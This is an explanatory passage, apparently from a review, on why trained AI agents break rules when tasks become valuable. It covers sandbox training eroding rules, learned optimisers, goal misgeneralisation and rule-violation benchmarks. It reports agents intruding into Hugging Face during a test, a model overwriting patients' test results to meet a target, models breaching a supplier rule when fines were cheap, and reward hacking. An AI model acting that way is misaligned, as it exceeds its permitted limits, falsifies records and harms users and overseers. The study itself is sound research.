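The paper's evolutionary model explains why an agent might choose actions in proportion to how often people reward them, instead of always choosing the one they reward more. In the model, many copies of an agent face the same situation, and in each round the environment rewards the same action for all of them. Only the copies that took that action reproduce.

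Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of rounds and the rule in the rest. If every copy always does the task, the whole population dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. If 80% of copies do the task and 20% follow the rule, the population survives and grows faster in the long run than it would with any other split. Over ten rounds, eight of which reward the task, it ends up 56% larger than a population that splits 90 to 10.

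The 80–20 split is good for the population but not for the people it serves, because a copy in that population takes the rewarded action only 68% of the time, while one that always did the task would take it 80% of the time. The result also depends on all copies having the same rewarded action. If each copy has its own user, who judges it independently, the population grows fastest when every copy does the task. If the copies share a rewarded action in only half the rounds, it grows fastest when 88% of them do the task.

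In the 144 situations, counting starts to fit people's rewards better than fixed weights do after about nine encounters per situation, and eventually fits them much better. But counting has 144 separate records to adjust rather than two weights, and it is better only on average. In one simulation, after 20,000 rounds, the counting agent still broke the rule more often than the fixed-weight agent in 20 of the 60 situations where people never reward a breach.

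The agent also has no record for requests more urgent than any it has met, so it breaks the rule half the time in those cases. Pooling records from similar situations can keep that rate near zero, but the agent has to recognise which situations are similar, and the model includes no account of how it would learn to do this.

### What task-only training undoes

Developers might later train the agent in a *sandbox*, a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether it completed the task. Every encounter there adds to the record in favour of breaking the rule. If people had taught the rule over 100 encounters, then after n sandbox encounters the probability of a breach is

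(1 + n)/(102 + n)

This reaches one half after 100 sandbox encounters. But if an evaluator checks one decision per encounter, a first breach is more likely than not within 12. With 1,000 encounters of human training, this reaches one half after 1,000 sandbox encounters, and a first breach is more likely than not within 37. The risk at each encounter grows roughly in proportion to n, so the accumulated risk grows roughly with n². Ten times as much human training therefore delays the first breach by a factor of only about three. If 100 copies run at once, a breach by at least one of them is more likely than not within 4 encounters, even after 1,000 encounters of human training.

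The reversal is slow only if the agent has a complete memory. If an agent instead moves its probability of a breach a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, it breaks the rule at least half the time after at most seven sandbox encounters, however long people trained it.

Brennan and colleagues connect this to an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' only measure of success was capturing a target, but the researchers caution that the incident doesn't show how the agents acquired their behaviour.

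### The cost of a mistaken prohibition

An absolute prohibition makes the forbidden action unavailable, so the agent can't take it however much it would gain, and later training can't make it available again. But the prohibition also can't adapt if it is wrong. For example, a ban on sharing medical records might keep them from an emergency doctor.

Brennan and colleagues treat a prohibition as the extreme case of a strong starting belief. The counting agent begins as if it had seen people reward each action once. A designer can instead start it with 10,000 imaginary encounters in which people rewarded keeping the rule. The table covers 139 real encounters. Its first two columns of figures are for people who never reward a breach, and the last is for people who reward one 5% of the time.

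| Starting belief | Rule right: expected breaches, one copy | Rule right: chance of no breach, 100 copies | Rule wrong: chance that 100 copies survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One imaginary encounter | 4.5 | under 0.01% | 92% |
| 10,000 imaginary encounters | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

In the last column, the deployment ends the first time the environment rewards a breach that no copy committed. With the prohibition, this takes 20 encounters on average. A very strong belief in the rule is nearly as fatal as the prohibition when the rule is wrong, and still allows some breaches when the rule is right. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend prohibitions only for specific situations where the designer is sure of the rule.

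Mistakes reduce growth so much largely because, in the model, copies that wrongly refuse leave no successors. Most users don't abandon an assistant after one unnecessary refusal. If copies that wrongly refuse left half the usual number of successors, a population that always refuses would grow fastest whenever people reward breaches half the time or less, so a prohibition that is wrong 5% of the time would not reduce growth. The model also leaves out asking a person what to do, which is often the best response to an unclear rule.

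### Small networks beyond their training range

Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks that received only P and C as inputs. Some learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others learned by trial and error to repeat their own rewarded actions, which is closer to how developers train agents. Networks of both kinds trained on either their newest experience alone or their whole history.

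The table gives the probability of a breach in situations where people never reward one. The first two columns of figures are for C = 2.5, at the highest task value in training and at twice that value. The last column averages over all 60 such situations after task-only training, with about 21 encounters in each.

| Learner | P = 3 | P = 6 | After task-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | 0.7% | 50% | 13% |
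| Prediction, whole history | 0.01% | 9% | 12% |
| Prediction, newest only | 1.5% | 8% | over 99% |
| Trial and error, whole history | 0% | 69% | 0.01% or less |
| Trial and error, newest only | 0% | 83% | 100% |

The networks trained by trial and error were not given a fixed penalty for breaking the rule, and they followed it perfectly throughout the training range. When the task was worth twice its highest value in training, they usually broke the rule. Perfect compliance in training is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will act when much more is at stake.

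Another network, trained to predict rewards from its newest experience, received an extra input marking situations where people never reward a breach. At P = 6, its probability of a breach was 43% with this input, compared with 8% without it. The trial-and-error network with a complete history resisted the sandbox's influence because keeping the rule was still rewarded more often in its record. These are averages over five runs of very small networks, and the researchers don't claim that language models behave the same way.

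### The weight a trained system carries

A system trained with the right λ may still act on a different one, because different weights can fit the same behaviour, as with weights inferred from people's driving. The thermostat chooses moderate heating at any weight between 4/3 and 2, so if its designer trains it with λ = 1.5 but it learns to act on 1.9, its behaviour in training is the same. In a draughtier house, where moderate heating costs 3.5 instead of 3, heating is still worthwhile at the designer's weight (6 − 5.25 = 0.75), but the thermostat turns it off (6 − 6.65 = −0.65).

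Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, analysed a particularly worrying form of this mismatch. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but searches for nothing, so it isn't an optimiser. Training is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that earn more reward. A *learned optimiser*, which they call a mesa-optimiser, is a trained network that runs its own search.

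A learned optimiser's internal objective only has to produce good results in training. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors might learn to search for red objects. Similarly, a learned optimiser might plan with too small a penalty for breaking a rule, and the error would stay hidden until a task became valuable enough to outweigh that penalty. The optimiser could then find effective ways to break the rule, whereas a system that merely malfunctioned would also fail at the task.

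This is a theoretical argument about what training could produce. Hubinger and colleagues support it with an analogy to evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced people who may decide not to have children.

### Shields without monsters

A system can also learn the wrong trade-off without being an optimiser. *Goal misgeneralisation* is the broader term for when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designer didn't intend, even though the training reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports an example in a gridworld where an agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields earn no points but protect against monsters.

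One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth collecting. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps had encountered situations without monsters and didn't make this mistake. The short episodes rewarded apples, not shields, but gave the agent little reason to learn when shields stop being useful.

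More varied training is the usual remedy. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The researchers state that their experiments don't demonstrate learned optimisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents learn the intended goal more reliably in gridworlds when training concentrates on levels where they fall furthest short of the best possible result.

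Language models can learn such shortcuts too. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A learned to favour that position. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar problem for honesty in theoretical terms. An agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training.

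### Recent tests in unfamiliar situations

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested what agents prefer when their training doesn't specify a preference. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects. Scores fitted to some of the pairs, one per object, correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had consistent preferences that their reward hadn't specified.

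Most of these agents had trained on one object and then another. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, and reversing the order could change the final preferences considerably. This is compatible with the small networks forgetting a rule almost at once, because the sandbox rewarded breaking that rule, while nothing in Brown and Young's second stage penalised the earlier preference.

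Tests of deployed language models measure the trade-offs the models make but don't show how training produced them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 simulated workplaces in which a performance target conflicts with a rule. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model overwrote the test results of the other 25 patients in the database so that they would qualify.

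The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models had rates of 25% or more. Demanding the target instead of just stating it raised the rate for eight models and lowered it for three. Many of these changes were small, so the test is only weak evidence that more pressure means more violations.

Models may not even apply a stable exchange rate. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money language models would accept in return for inconvenience to a user. Switching the prompt from English to another language usually raised the amount, sometimes by up to a hundredfold.

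*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) came closest to testing whether a model treats a penalty as a price. The researchers told 12 models to buy printer toner cheaply and gave them a rule that required environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. With the rule alone, ten models complied every time. The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time.

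The fine equalled the saving and would probably never be charged, so breaking the rule was the cheaper choice. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine. But cost doesn't explain every violation. When the prompt called certification optional and described a likely audit with a $7,200 fine, Gemini complied only 18% of the time, even though the expected fine exceeded the saving.

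These penalties were in the prompt, not in the training reward, and the saving stayed the same throughout. Brennan and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, a more direct experiment that would train a language model on human judgments and then raise the task's value while keeping the rule fixed.
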